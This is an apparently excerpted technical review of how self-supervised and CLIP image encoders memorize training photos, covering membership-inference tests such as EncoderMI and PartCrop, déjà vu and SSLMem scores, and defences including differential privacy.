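Many datasets have no clean classes. A street scene might contain a bus, two cyclists and a dog, so no single label would be correct. One test for CLIP models replaces the class with a list of objects that a detector finds in the image. *Captured by Captions (2025)* argues that the result then depends on the detector's accuracy, and that the list leaves out spatial relationships and visual patterns. For example, if the encoder had memorized that the dog was sitting on the bus, the list would not show it.

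### EncoderMI

Membership tests avoid the problem of classes because they only predict whether an image was in the training set. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that contrastive training makes the embeddings of different crops of the same image more similar. If an encoder has overfitted, this similarity should be higher for training images than for new ones.

The test has four steps.

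1. Make ten altered versions of the candidate image, using random crops and changes such as flipping or colour distortion.
2. Embed all ten with the target encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 numbers.
4. Feed the numbers to a small classifier that answers "member" or "non-member".

To train the classifier, the attacker needs examples with known answers. Liu and colleagues get these by training their own "shadow encoder" on half of a separate set of 20,000 images. They compute the 45 similarities for images in both halves and train the classifier to tell the halves apart. A simpler version averages the similarities and applies a threshold.

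They tested the method on encoders they had trained with MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, on 10,000 images from each of three small research datasets. Half the test images had been in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny photos in ten classes, the best version was right 86.2% of the time when the attacker did not know the kind of training data, the network's architecture or the training method. Knowing all three raised this to 91.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, accuracy ranged from 88.7% to 96.5%.

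These encoders were trained for 1,600 epochs on unusually small datasets. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rises as the training set shrinks, because the encoder overfits more. The figures are therefore a poor guide to models trained on hundreds of millions of images.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP and report accuracy between 66% and 75%, but the experiment's design makes the result hard to interpret. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so they collected images from Google and Flickr that might have been in it. To get images that were definitely not in it, they joined pairs of photos side by side. Two crops of a joined picture can come from two unrelated photos, and any reasonable encoder would give such crops different embeddings. The classifier could therefore score well by detecting joined pictures, even if CLIP had memorized nothing.

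### PartCrop

EncoderMI works best when the encoder was trained by matching crops and the attacker imitates those crops. In *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) sought a test that works without knowledge of the training method. They observed that an encoder responds more sharply to small parts of an object, such as a dog's muzzle, in training images than in new ones.

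The PartCrop attack takes 128 random crops, each covering 8% to 20% of the candidate image. It embeds each crop and compares the result with the encoder's feature map of the full image, which has a separate vector for each region. For a crop of a swan's beak, the similarity might be high in the region around the beak and low elsewhere. PartCrop converts these similarities into a probability distribution over regions and measures how far that distribution is from a flat one and from random noise, which gives two numbers per crop. A small network then classifies the image from all 256 numbers. The attacker needs the whole feature map, and an interface that returns only one summary vector per image would not provide it.

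Crop size also affects the attack's accuracy. With crops covering only 1% to 3% of the image, the attack did no better than guessing on two of the three encoders, probably because such crops contain too little of any part. Accuracy also dropped sharply with crops covering 50% to 100%, which often include the whole object.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on three encoders, including a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches rather than matching crops. They assumed a strong attacker who could train the classifier on half of the training images and half of the test images. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, with EncoderMI first and PartCrop second.

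| Encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 53.2 / 57.7 | 51.7 / 58.4 | 50.2 / 66.4 |
| DINO | 66.4 / 59.1 | 55.5 / 60.6 | 63.9 / 56.1 |
| MoCo | 60.8 / 78.8 | 57.3 / 77.2 | 62.3 / 73.8 |

EncoderMI does little better than guessing on MAE, which is expected because it was designed for encoders that match crops. PartCrop beats guessing in every case, but EncoderMI is more accurate on DINO for two of the three datasets. EncoderMI also does far worse on MoCo here than in its original experiments, probably partly because the training sets here are larger (50,000 to 100,000 images).

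PartCrop is weaker when the attacker has none of the target's data and must train the classifier on a different dataset. Accuracy was below 58% in 15 of 18 such combinations of encoder and datasets, though it reached 78.6% in the best one. For an MAE trained on COCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects each, accuracy was 55.2% even when the attacker had access to half the data. For a MoCo encoder, accuracy was 66.0% when it was trained on all of ImageNet, but fell to 51.4% when the training set grew to about 13 million images.

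Meehan and colleagues found a lot of déjà vu memorization in VICReg, but PartCrop was right only 55.3% of the time on a VICReg encoder trained on CIFAR100, and EncoderMI only 50.6%. PartCrop's errors were mostly missed members, because it found only 14% of them, but about 80% of the images it flagged were members. The two studies used different datasets, so their results do not conflict, but they are a reason not to treat a weak membership result as proof that an encoder leaks nothing about its training images.

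### Why membership tests recover no content

Both methods need the complete candidate image because they crop it themselves, so an attacker who has only the patch of water cannot use them. This kind of attack can also work without crops. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) infers membership from the length of an embedding, which cosine similarity discards, and reports that this works as well as or better than earlier methods in many settings, with fewer queries. But its attacker also starts with the full image and learns only whether it was in the training set.

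High similarity between crops does not prove membership either. Wang and colleagues point out that an encoder can embed versions of an image close together because the image is easy or resembles others in the training set. Almost any encoder will produce similar embeddings for crops of a photo that shows only calm water. Their measure, SSLMem, corrects for this with a second encoder that was not trained on the photo, whereas EncoderMI and PartCrop use only the target encoder when they classify a candidate.

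False alarms would be a serious problem for an attacker who tried to recover a photo by generating many possible versions and testing each one, even if one version were exactly right. When the attacker knows the full training setup, EncoderMI correctly flags 93.5% of members on CIFAR10, and when half the candidates are members, 90.1% of the images it flags are members. These figures imply that it wrongly flags about 10% of non-members. Among 1,000 candidates with one real training image, it would wrongly flag about 100, so any flagged image would have only about a 1% chance of being the real one.

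The tests are better suited to someone who already has a particular image and good reason to suspect it was used for training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a photographer could check whether a company had trained on the photographer's pictures without permission. They also describe a more harmful use, in which hospitals train an encoder together and one tests whether a particular medical image came from another's patients.

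## Training settings, layers and defences that change leakage

The 33-point déjà vu score came from a VICReg encoder tested at the projector's output. Meehan and colleagues also varied the training time, amount of data, network, loss and layer tested. Several of these changed the score a great deal while hardly affecting the encoder's accuracy, so a developer may be able to reduce leakage by choosing better settings. Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee but lowers accuracy much more.

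### Training time and amount of data

With 300,000 training images, VICReg's déjà vu score rose from under 10 percentage points at 250 epochs to over 30 at 1,000.

Meehan and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs on sets of 100,000 to 500,000 images, and the memorization score stayed about level across dataset sizes. This is surprising, because more data usually reduces overfitting. A likely reason is that training used each image about 1,000 times regardless of dataset size, so the model could still learn to associate a particular patch of water with the swan in the same image.

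If that is right, an encoder that makes only a few passes through billions of images should memorize much less. The experiment did not test this, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that open-source models typically memorize less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. The level score on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about encoders trained on far larger collections.

### Why a linear probe misses the problem

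The linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers use to check for overfitting, did not detect VICReg's growing memorization during training. It was also misleading when the training set grew, because the gap between its accuracy on training images and on new ones shrank by more than half while the déjà vu score stayed level.

The probe gets the whole photo, which is probably the decisive difference. When the swan is visible, the encoder can produce a swan-like embedding without having memorized anything, so a memorized link between the water and the swan adds nothing to the probe's accuracy. The déjà vu test hides the swan, so the link can affect its result.

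The probe can also overfit by itself. On VICReg's backbone it has about two million weights (2,048 × 1,000), and a training set of 100,000 images has only 100 per class. More images reduce this overfitting no matter what the encoder has memorized, which may explain why the gap shrank.

### Model size and training method

Larger networks memorized more. ResNets with 18 or 34 layers had lower memorization scores than those with 50 or 101 layers, which behaved much alike. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, showed the same trend less strongly.

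The training method made a bigger difference. The table shows the déjà vu score and the linear probe accuracy on new images that Meehan and colleagues report for each method.

| Training method | Déjà vu score | Probe accuracy, projector output (%) | Probe accuracy, backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 33.2 | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 33.7 | 54.4 |
| DINO | 14.5 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
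| SimCLR | 10.0 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 55.3 | 61.1 |
| BYOL | 8.0 | 54.3 | 59.4 |

Barlow Twins is closely related to VICReg and also discourages coordinates from varying together. BYOL, like DINO, trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have almost the same backbone accuracy, but their scores differ by a factor of three, which a developer who compared only accuracy would miss. BYOL has the lowest score and the best accuracy of the self-supervised methods, so at least on this test, an encoder does not have to memorize more to be more accurate.

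However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the projectors differ too. VICReg's has three layers and outputs 8,192 numbers, while SimCLR's has two layers and outputs 256. The scores are for the projector's output, and the two methods rank in the opposite order at the backbone.

### Weights in the loss

VICReg's λ, the weight on the loss term that pulls the embeddings of two crops of a photo together, strongly affects leakage. In runs on 100,000 images, the déjà vu score was close to its maximum at the recommended value of 25. Larger values reduced it significantly and barely changed the probe's accuracy. Similarly, SimCLR memorizes the most photos when its temperature τ is within a narrow range, and far fewer outside it.

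It seems odd that pulling crops together harder would weaken a memorized link between them. This is possibly because the two terms that keep embeddings spread out then count for relatively less. The encoder may then be less able to distinguish one patch of water from another, which it must do before linking a patch to a particular swan. Meehan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Changing λ or τ adds no compute to a training run, which makes it the least demanding defence they found. Choosing the value is harder because the risky range could shift with the dataset or the network, and locating it with this test requires training a pair of models at each value.

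### Removing the projector

Meehan and colleagues repeated the test at each layer from VICReg's backbone to the projector's output. Nearly all the memorization appeared in the last two of the projector's three layers. At the backbone and the first projector layer, the target and reference models were about equally accurate. This fits how VICReg learns, since the loss applies to the projector's output and directly rewards matching outputs for every crop of an image.

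Most practitioners discard the projector, so an attacker who has only a VICReg backbone would learn little from this test. But SimCLR's backbone leaked about as much as its projector, and markedly more than VICReg's backbone. Meehan and colleagues attribute this to SimCLR's shorter projector, which puts the backbone closer to the loss. They also repeated the dam experiment with SimCLR's backbone alone, and a crop showing only water still retrieved images of dams.

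SimCLR's score of 10.0 is therefore a poor guide to the risk of publishing a SimCLR backbone. Even for VICReg, a score near zero means only that nearest-neighbour search on the backbone's output finds little. An attacker with the model's parameters could train new layers on top of the backbone to look for information that the search misses. The experiment did not include this attack.

### Fine-tuning

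Developers often fine-tune an encoder, or train it further for a specific task. Meehan and colleagues fine-tuned a VICReg model, already trained for 1,000 epochs, for another 20 to classify the same photos by label. The déjà vu score fell significantly in the first few epochs while accuracy on new images rose. After five epochs the score began to climb, and by the end it was almost back to its original value.

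Stopping after about five epochs would have kept the benefit. It isn't clear why the score recovered, because the second round of training used the same photos as the first. The old links may have resurfaced, or the model may have formed new ones as it learned to predict "black swan" from crops of the swan photo. The situation is different when a company fine-tunes a public encoder on its own photos, because the further training doesn't use the original ones.

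### How researchers estimate SSLMem

The déjà vu score detects only links between a background and a labelled object. SSLMem needs no labels. Its score is $A_g(x) - A_f(x)$, where $A_f(x)$ is the average distance between the embeddings of a photo's altered versions in encoders trained with the photo, and $A_g(x)$ is the same average in encoders trained without it.

Computing this exactly would require training several encoders with and without each photo. Wang and colleagues instead train two encoders that share most of their data. For CIFAR10, both train on the same 40,000 images, and each also trains on 5,000 images that are not in the other's training set. The second encoder needs replacement images because removing 10% of its data without replacing it made all its embeddings worse, which would have inflated the scores. They then rescale the results to lie between −1 and 1.

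For a masked autoencoder (MAE), images used to train only the first encoder scored 0.307 on average, and images used to train only the second scored −0.312. Images used to train both scored almost exactly zero. Images used to train neither should also have scored about zero, but they averaged 0.100. This suggests that the two encoders differed slightly in general, so a small positive score for one image is not good evidence that the first encoder memorized it. The gap between 0.307 and 0.100 is still large, and a statistical test on 5,000 images per group indicates that it was almost certainly not due to chance.

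Unusual images get the highest memorization scores. Different self-supervised methods tend to memorize the same images, especially when they share an architecture, while supervised networks memorize different ones. *Captured by Captions* found that only 47 of 500 memorized samples overlapped between CLIP and a self-supervised encoder. CLIP can memorize an ordinary image if the caption is wrong or imprecise.

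### Whether accuracy depends on memorization

Wang and colleagues argue that encoders need memorization to work well on new tasks. They trained an MAE on 25,000 CIFAR10 images, removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorized ones, and trained it again. Accuracy on CIFAR10 and two other datasets fell more than when they removed the same number of images at random.

In a similar experiment on ImageNet, the encoder's accuracy was 69.9% with all the data. It fell to 66.5% without the 20,000 most memorized images and to 67.6% without 20,000 random ones. The difference between the two removals, about one percentage point, is roughly as large as the variation between repeated runs, though the pattern recurs across several tasks.

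The removal experiments have another explanation. The most memorized images are unusual, and an encoder that never sees unusual images will probably do worse on them whether or not it memorizes anything. Wang and colleagues also added a penalty for embedding altered versions of an image too close together, which lowered both memorization and accuracy. But the encoder learns partly by bringing those versions together, so the penalty could hurt accuracy directly.

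Other results suggest that reducing memorization does not have to reduce accuracy. BYOL combined the lowest déjà vu score with high accuracy, and changes to λ and τ reduced memorization with almost no loss of accuracy. *MultiMem* (2026) found that, among models trained on combinations of data types such as images, text and audio, those that memorized more generalized worse. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the studies measure memorization differently. Together, they make it unlikely that every kind of memorization helps accuracy, and the kind an attacker can exploit may be unnecessary.

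### Where the network stores it

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, apply SSLMem to the output of each layer, with a different scaling:

$$\frac{A_g(x) - A_f(x)}{A_g(x) + A_f(x)}$$

For a small ResNet trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, the average memorization score over 100 random training images rises from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth. The increase is spread across the layers, at about 0.03 per layer. The score reaches 0.82 for the 50 most memorized images, which means that altered versions of an image lie about ten times as far apart in an encoder that never trained on the image as in one that did. In vision transformers, the fully connected layers add more memorization than the attention layers, which combine information from different patches.

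They also score single units, each of which is one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average response to the training image that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average response to all the others, then

$$\text{UnitMem} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit whose activation is 9 for one swan photo and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. Units with high scores occur throughout the encoder, even in the first layer. In supervised networks, units in the later layers respond to whole classes instead.

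Deleting these units as a defence would substantially reduce the model's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 10% of units with the highest scores, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 70.4% to 49.2%. Switching off random units reduced it to 56.8%, and switching off the lowest-scoring ones reduced it to 62.6%.

Memorization throughout the backbone is consistent with the finding that VICReg's backbone leaked almost nothing. A unit can respond strongly to the whole swan photo without linking the water to the swan, and an attacker who has only the water would need that link.

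### Whether a high SSLMem score means that data can be extracted

Because SSLMem starts from the complete photo, a high score does not by itself mean that an attacker could recover anything hidden.

The score also covers more of the encoder's output than many attackers would see. Wang and colleagues compute it on the vectors for all the patches, which gives 49,344 numbers for their smallest transformer, compared with 192 in the summary vector that a classifier would use. Memorization in the patch vectors therefore counts towards the score even if an attacker can obtain only the summary vector.

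If SSLMem predicted extraction, encoders with higher SSLMem scores would also leak more in the déjà vu test. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on three encoders. The déjà vu columns give the percentage of training images that the test classified as memorized.

| Encoder | SSLMem, CIFAR10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR10 (%) | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4 | 0.271 | 21.3 |
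| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5 | 0.309 | 20.1 |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2 | 0.311 | 20.6 |

MAE has the lowest SSLMem and the highest déjà vu result on both datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that MAE's training, which hides most of each image, creates strong links between background fragments and objects. On ImageNet, MAE's déjà vu result is only about one percentage point above the others, though they call it much higher. The table covers only three encoders and the gaps are small, so it can't establish that the two measures are opposed, but it doesn't support using one to predict the other.

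Wang and colleagues found almost equal results for DINO and VICReg, whereas Meehan and colleagues found a score for VICReg more than twice DINO's. Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs instead of 1,000 and reported a share of images instead of a gap in accuracy, so one study's ranking of methods may not hold under another's settings.

SSLMem could still indirectly help an attacker or a developer decide where to look for memorized data. If an encoder has a unit that responds almost only to one photo, someone with access to the parameters could search for the image that activates that unit most. If that image were recognizable as the photo, it would be much stronger evidence of extraction than the SSLMem score.

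### Fewer passes and fewer duplicates

Stopping training earlier is an obvious defence, given how much the déjà vu score grew after 250 epochs. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with SSLMem. When they trained an MAE on CIFAR10, its loss and accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs but memorization kept increasing, so the later epochs added risk for little benefit. A developer would have to find the right stopping point for each method and dataset, and could not use the probe's train-test gap to do so.

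Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of an image from the training data, should help for a similar reason. An encoder trains on an image with ten copies ten times as often as on an image with one. But deduplication cannot protect a photo that occurs only once, and 1,000 epochs are enough for an encoder to memorize many such photos.

Duplicates can also hide leakage from the déjà vu test. If one copy of the swan photo is in the target model's training set and another is in the reference model's, both models may infer the swan from the water. The test would then attribute the inference to a correlation between water and swans, although both models had memorized the photo.

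### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. Let 𝒟 and 𝒟′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let ℳ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D}) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D}') \in O] + \delta$$

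The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose *O* contains every model that would let an attacker infer the black swan from its patch of water, and that training without the photo produces such a model 1% of the time. If ε is 1 and we ignore δ, training with the photo produces one at most 2.7% of the time. If ε is 10, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so the limit is far above 100% and rules out nothing. The guarantee covers every possible attack, including future ones, but when ε is this large, protection in practice depends on real attacks being much weaker than the theoretical worst case.

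The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss most quickly. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise in proportion to the most that one example could change the sum.

This works poorly with contrastive losses, because each image also serves as a wrong answer for every other image in the batch, so adding one image can change all the gradients. To address this, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) split each batch into random groups, compare images only within a group, and limit each group's gradient separately in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*. For a batch of 8,192 image-text pairs in 512 groups, their formulas give the following limits.

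| Unit whose gradient is limited | Most that one pair can change the sum | Largest possible sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair | 16,385*C* | 8,192*C* | 0.5 |
| Whole batch | 2*C* | *C* | 0.5 |
| Each group | 2*C* | 512*C* | 256 |

The noise grows with the value in the second column, so the ratio indicates how far the useful signal could rise above the noise. Using groups gives a much better ratio, but each pair is compared with only about 15 others instead of 8,191.

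### What differential privacy costs

Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photos of pedestrians with written descriptions, then measured how often the model ranked the right description of a new photo in its top ten. The rate was 15.5% before fine-tuning and 87.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With their differentially private method, it was 55.8% at ε = 1 and 65.9% at the looser setting of ε = 10, which is still 22 percentage points below ordinary fine-tuning. Logit-DP, a private method from 2025, reached only 16.4% at ε = 10 and took 72 hours to train, compared with about three for the new method.

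On a second set of pedestrian photos, a membership test calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of non-members identified 65.2% of members after ordinary fine-tuning and none after private fine-tuning.

The privacy guarantee in these results covers only the fine-tuning data, not the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used to train CLIP. Private training from scratch is much harder. On CIFAR10, a small ResNet with random parameters gave a probe accuracy of 30.6%, and private training at ε = 10 raised this only to 42.3%. The ordinary SimCLR encoder that Wang and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 77.1%, though with a larger network.

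MAE suits DP-SGD better because its loss for one image doesn't depend on the others. Wang and colleagues trained one privately on CIFAR10, with these results:

| Privacy budget ε | SSLMem | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.307 | 69.4 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 0.107 | 33.7 |

The loss of accuracy is severe, but it would probably be smaller on a large dataset. Private training works best with very large batches, and CIFAR10 is too small for the batches that the method's developers used. In their study of single units, Wang and colleagues found that some units kept high UnitMem scores at ε = 8, even though the average fell.

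Results on medical images are more encouraging. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 153,255 chest X-rays with and without differential privacy, then fine-tuned them on five other X-ray datasets. The networks learned from labels, so the study measures how much differential privacy in pre-training reduces performance in general, but not in self-supervised learning specifically. Models are scored on how reliably they rank X-rays with a given finding above those without it, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows average scores over the five datasets.

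| Starting network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary training | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, private training | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 73.2 |

Protecting the original X-rays lowered performance by about three points with ordinary fine-tuning and five with private fine-tuning. At the strict privacy budget, the privately trained X-ray network outperformed DINOv3, which had learned from a much larger collection of general images. A hospital with enough X-rays may therefore get better results by training privately on relevant data than by starting from a public encoder.

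The protection also depends on what counts as one example. Li and colleagues count each image-text pair as one example, so someone who appears in fifty training photos has a much weaker guarantee than someone who appears in one.

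## Measuring leakage in released encoders

The two-model test needs a second encoder trained on separate photographs, which released encoders lack. Developers have usually trained the released encoder on all the available data. The published versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO were trained on the whole ImageNet training set, and the validation set is too small to train another encoder on. Larger models also require a lot of compute to train. Kokhlikyan and colleagues needed about ten days on 32 A100 GPUs to train one CLIP model on 40 million image-caption pairs, a tenth of the number OpenAI used.

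Most other memorization scores also require a second encoder, including SSLMem and the score for CLIP in *Captured by Captions*. UnitMem, Wang and colleagues' score for single units, needs only one encoder, but it does not test whether an attacker could infer a hidden part of a photo.

At NeurIPS in December 2024, Kokhlikyan and colleagues presented a one-model test. It keeps the nearest-neighbour attack on the encoder but replaces the reference encoder with a much simpler model whose only task is to predict the hidden object from the background.

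### What counts as memorized

Let *v* be the visible part of a training example, such as a patch of water, and *t* the hidden part, such as the label "black swan". Let *f* be the encoder, *h* a method for turning its embeddings into answers, and μ(*t* | *v*) the probability of *t* given *v* across the whole data distribution. The example is memorized if

$$h(f, v) = t \quad \text{while} \quad \arg\max_{t'} \mu(t' \mid v) \neq t$$

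Memorization here means that an attacker can use the encoder to infer the hidden part of an image even though it isn't the most likely value given the visible part. Suppose the visible part shows water, and similar water appears with a goose 45% of the time and with a black swan 35% of the time. The best guess without the encoder is "goose", so a correct answer of "black swan" counts as memorization. If black swans were more common than geese in such images, the same answer would count as correlation.

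Read literally, the definition is too permissive. It requires only that some suitable *h* exist, so a method that always answers "black swan" would satisfy the first condition for every photo of a black swan. The test avoids this problem by fixing *h* in advance as a vote among nearest neighbours. The second condition is also a sharp cut-off. An encoder that has memorized nothing but picks the second most likely bird will sometimes be right, and each of those lucky answers counts as memorization.

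The alternative is a leave-one-out definition, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues adapt from Feldman's work on classifiers. If $f_D$ is an encoder trained on dataset *D* and *z* is the example, then *z* is memorized if

$$h(f_D, v) = t \quad \text{while} \quad h(f_{D \setminus z}, v) \neq t$$

This definition asks whether training on the photo changed the answer, whereas the one-model definition compares the encoder with an ideal guesser.

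The two definitions can give different results for the same photo. If geese are likelier but an encoder would have predicted "black swan" even without training on the photo, the photo is memorized under the one-model definition but not under the leave-one-out definition. If swans are the likeliest birds but an imperfect encoder predicts "goose" until it trains on the photo, the photo is memorized only under the leave-one-out definition.

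Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that the two definitions should give similar overall rates for models that generalize well. Part of their argument is that the rate under the one-model definition cannot exceed any real predictor's error rate on new photos. A photo counts as memorized under that definition only if the best possible guesser would get it wrong, and no real predictor is wrong less often than that guesser. This limit is very loose because classifiers usually fail to identify an ImageNet object from its background alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two rates are close.

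### Substitutes for the reference encoder

μ is unknown, so the test needs a model that approximates the ideal guesser. For ImageNet, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried a ResNet-50 classifier trained directly on background crops to predict the label of the missing object. They trained it on 300,000 images, 300 from each class, and measured memorization on a different 300,000. The separation matters because a classifier trained on the swan photo could memorize that its water goes with a swan, and the test would then count memorization as correlation. Training took one machine with eight GPUs. They note that the same classifier can be used to test every encoder trained on the same dataset.

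Their other substitute for images is a naive Bayes classifier, which sees words instead of pixels. An object detector, Grounded-SAM, tags each background crop with the things it finds. The classifier keeps the *k* tags with the highest detector scores, $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and picks the class

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \; P(t) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(w_i \mid t)$$

Here P(*t*) is how common the class is, and P(*w* | *t*) is how often the tag appears in backgrounds of that class. The method is "naive" because it treats the tags as independent within each class. Every class has 300 images, so P(*t*) is the same for all classes and has no effect. The following numbers are invented.

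| Class | P(water) | P(reeds) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Black swan | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gondola | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The classifier predicts "goose", so if the encoder's neighbours are mostly black swans, the photo counts as memorized. Now suppose the detector also tags a lawn, which appears behind 50% of swans and 30% of geese. The products become 0.09 for the swan and 0.06 for the goose, so the classifier predicts "black swan" and the photo counts as correlated, even though the encoder hasn't changed. A reference that uses too little of the background therefore overstates how much the encoder has memorized.

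CLIP needs a different substitute because the attacker starts from a caption and tries to infer the objects in the picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used GTE, a text embedding model that played no part in training CLIP. GTE finds the public captions most similar to the training caption, and the objects in their pictures become its predictions. If the caption "buddha bowl on wood background" leads GTE to pictures with bowls and tables, a correct answer of "bowl" from CLIP is not evidence that it memorized the photo.

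### How closely the totals match

Kokhlikyan and colleagues checked the shortcut on encoders they could test both ways. For VICReg and Barlow Twins trained on 300,000 images, the ResNet-50 version gave déjà vu scores similar to those from the two-model test. Both versions gave DINO a much lower score. With naive Bayes, the scores fell as the number of tags grew, as expected when the reference gets better at exploiting correlations.

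For CLIP, the match depends more on the settings. The table gives the precision gap, then the recall gap, from *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) for a CLIP model trained on 40 million stock photos. Each gap is the share of training pairs where the target model names the objects better than the reference model, minus the share where it does worse. CLIP can search the public set by comparing the caption with other captions, as GTE does, or with the images themselves.

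| Neighbours used | Two-model test | One-model test, caption search | One-model test, image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 / 0.030 | 0.033 / 0.038 | 0.014 / 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.060 / 0.064 | 0.098 / 0.065 | 0.094 / 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.054 / 0.063 | 0.218 / 0.061 | 0.190 / 0.107 |

Kokhlikyan and colleagues say their one-model test slightly overestimates memorization. That is fair for their main setting, which uses ten neighbours and predicts ten objects per image, where the precision gap is 0.068 with one model and 0.055 with two. But with 100 neighbours and all objects, the one-model gap is about four times the two-model gap.

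The likely reason is that the target and the reference are now different kinds of model. In the two-model test, both encoders have the same design and equally large training sets, so neither should be better at guessing objects in general, and their lucky guesses roughly cancel out. GTE and CLIP would differ in skill even if CLIP had memorized nothing, and the one-model test counts that difference as memorization. The test could also understate leakage, if the reference were better than the encoder at using correlations. Running it on images the encoder never trained on would measure the error, because the true gap there is zero. ImageNet's validation set is large enough for this, though too small to train a matching second encoder.

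### Why a single photo is hard to judge

Agreement is much weaker on individual photos. Even within the two-model test, the reference models' correct answers overlap by only about 40%, so the shortcut did not create the disagreement. Kokhlikyan and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign of considerable noise in estimating correlations.

Suppose the 40% is the overlap as a share of all the photos that either of two equally accurate references gets right. Each model then shares

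$$\frac{2 \times 0.4}{1 + 0.4} \approx 57\%$$

of its correct answers with the other. If the target encoder also labels those photos correctly, about 43 of every 100 that count as correlated with one reference would count as memorized with the other. The total barely changes because about as many photos move in the opposite direction.

The simpler references disagree to a similar degree. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested them on the photos that reference encoders trained with VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO all labelled correctly. These should be the clearest cases of correlation. The ResNet-50 labelled 58% of them correctly, and naive Bayes labelled 59% correctly with 20 tags but only 32% with one. Among the most confident predictions, the ResNet-50 figure rises to 86%, but that group may contain only a few dozen photos, because its reported percentages are all multiples of 1/37.

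One reference model's failure to identify an object from the background is therefore weak evidence that an encoder memorized the photo, and failures by several references make the claim stronger. Kokhlikyan and colleagues show a shopping cart that can be identified correctly from the background using the neighbours from released VICReg, while both the ResNet-50 and naive Bayes get it wrong. Two references are still few, but a ResNet-50 takes little compute to train, so a tester could train twenty on different samples of ImageNet and report how many infer the cart. This would still test only one training run of the released encoder, so it would not show whether another run on the same photos would have memorized the cart.

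Kokhlikyan and colleagues also rank photos by a memorization confidence. If *H* is entropy, then

$$\text{MemConf}(x) = H(\text{reference}) - H(\text{neighbours})$$

The value is high when the encoder's neighbours nearly all have the same label and the reference's prediction is uncertain. It is useful for finding candidates to inspect, but zero is not a meaningful threshold. A classifier that spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 classes has an entropy of 6.9, while the entropy of a vote among 100 neighbours cannot exceed 4.6. The score would therefore be 2.3 even if both the encoder's vote and the reference's prediction were as uncertain as possible.

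### Results for released encoders

The released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO all showed some memorization, but less than versions trained on 300,000 images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger training set helps the encoders generalize better. VICReg and Barlow Twins again memorized more than DINO.

The direction of the change is fairly credible. The ResNet-50 reference stayed the same, so an encoder that had merely become better at predicting objects from backgrounds should have scored higher, not lower. The cause is less clear, because Meehan and colleagues found that VICReg's score hardly changed between 100,000 and 500,000 images. Released encoders were also trained on nearly all of ImageNet, including the photos that the tester uses as the public set, while the smaller encoders were not trained on those photos. This difference could raise or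 lower the score.

The released CLIP model used a ResNet-50 and was trained on YFCC15M, a dataset of 15 million image-caption pairs. With ten neighbours and ten predicted objects, its precision and recall gaps were both about 0.07, meaning that on each measure it beat GTE on about seven more training pairs per hundred than it lost to GTE. The stock-photo model had gaps of 0.07 and 0.06 in the same setting. The finding that released encoders leak less therefore comes from the ImageNet models and does not apply to the released CLIP model.

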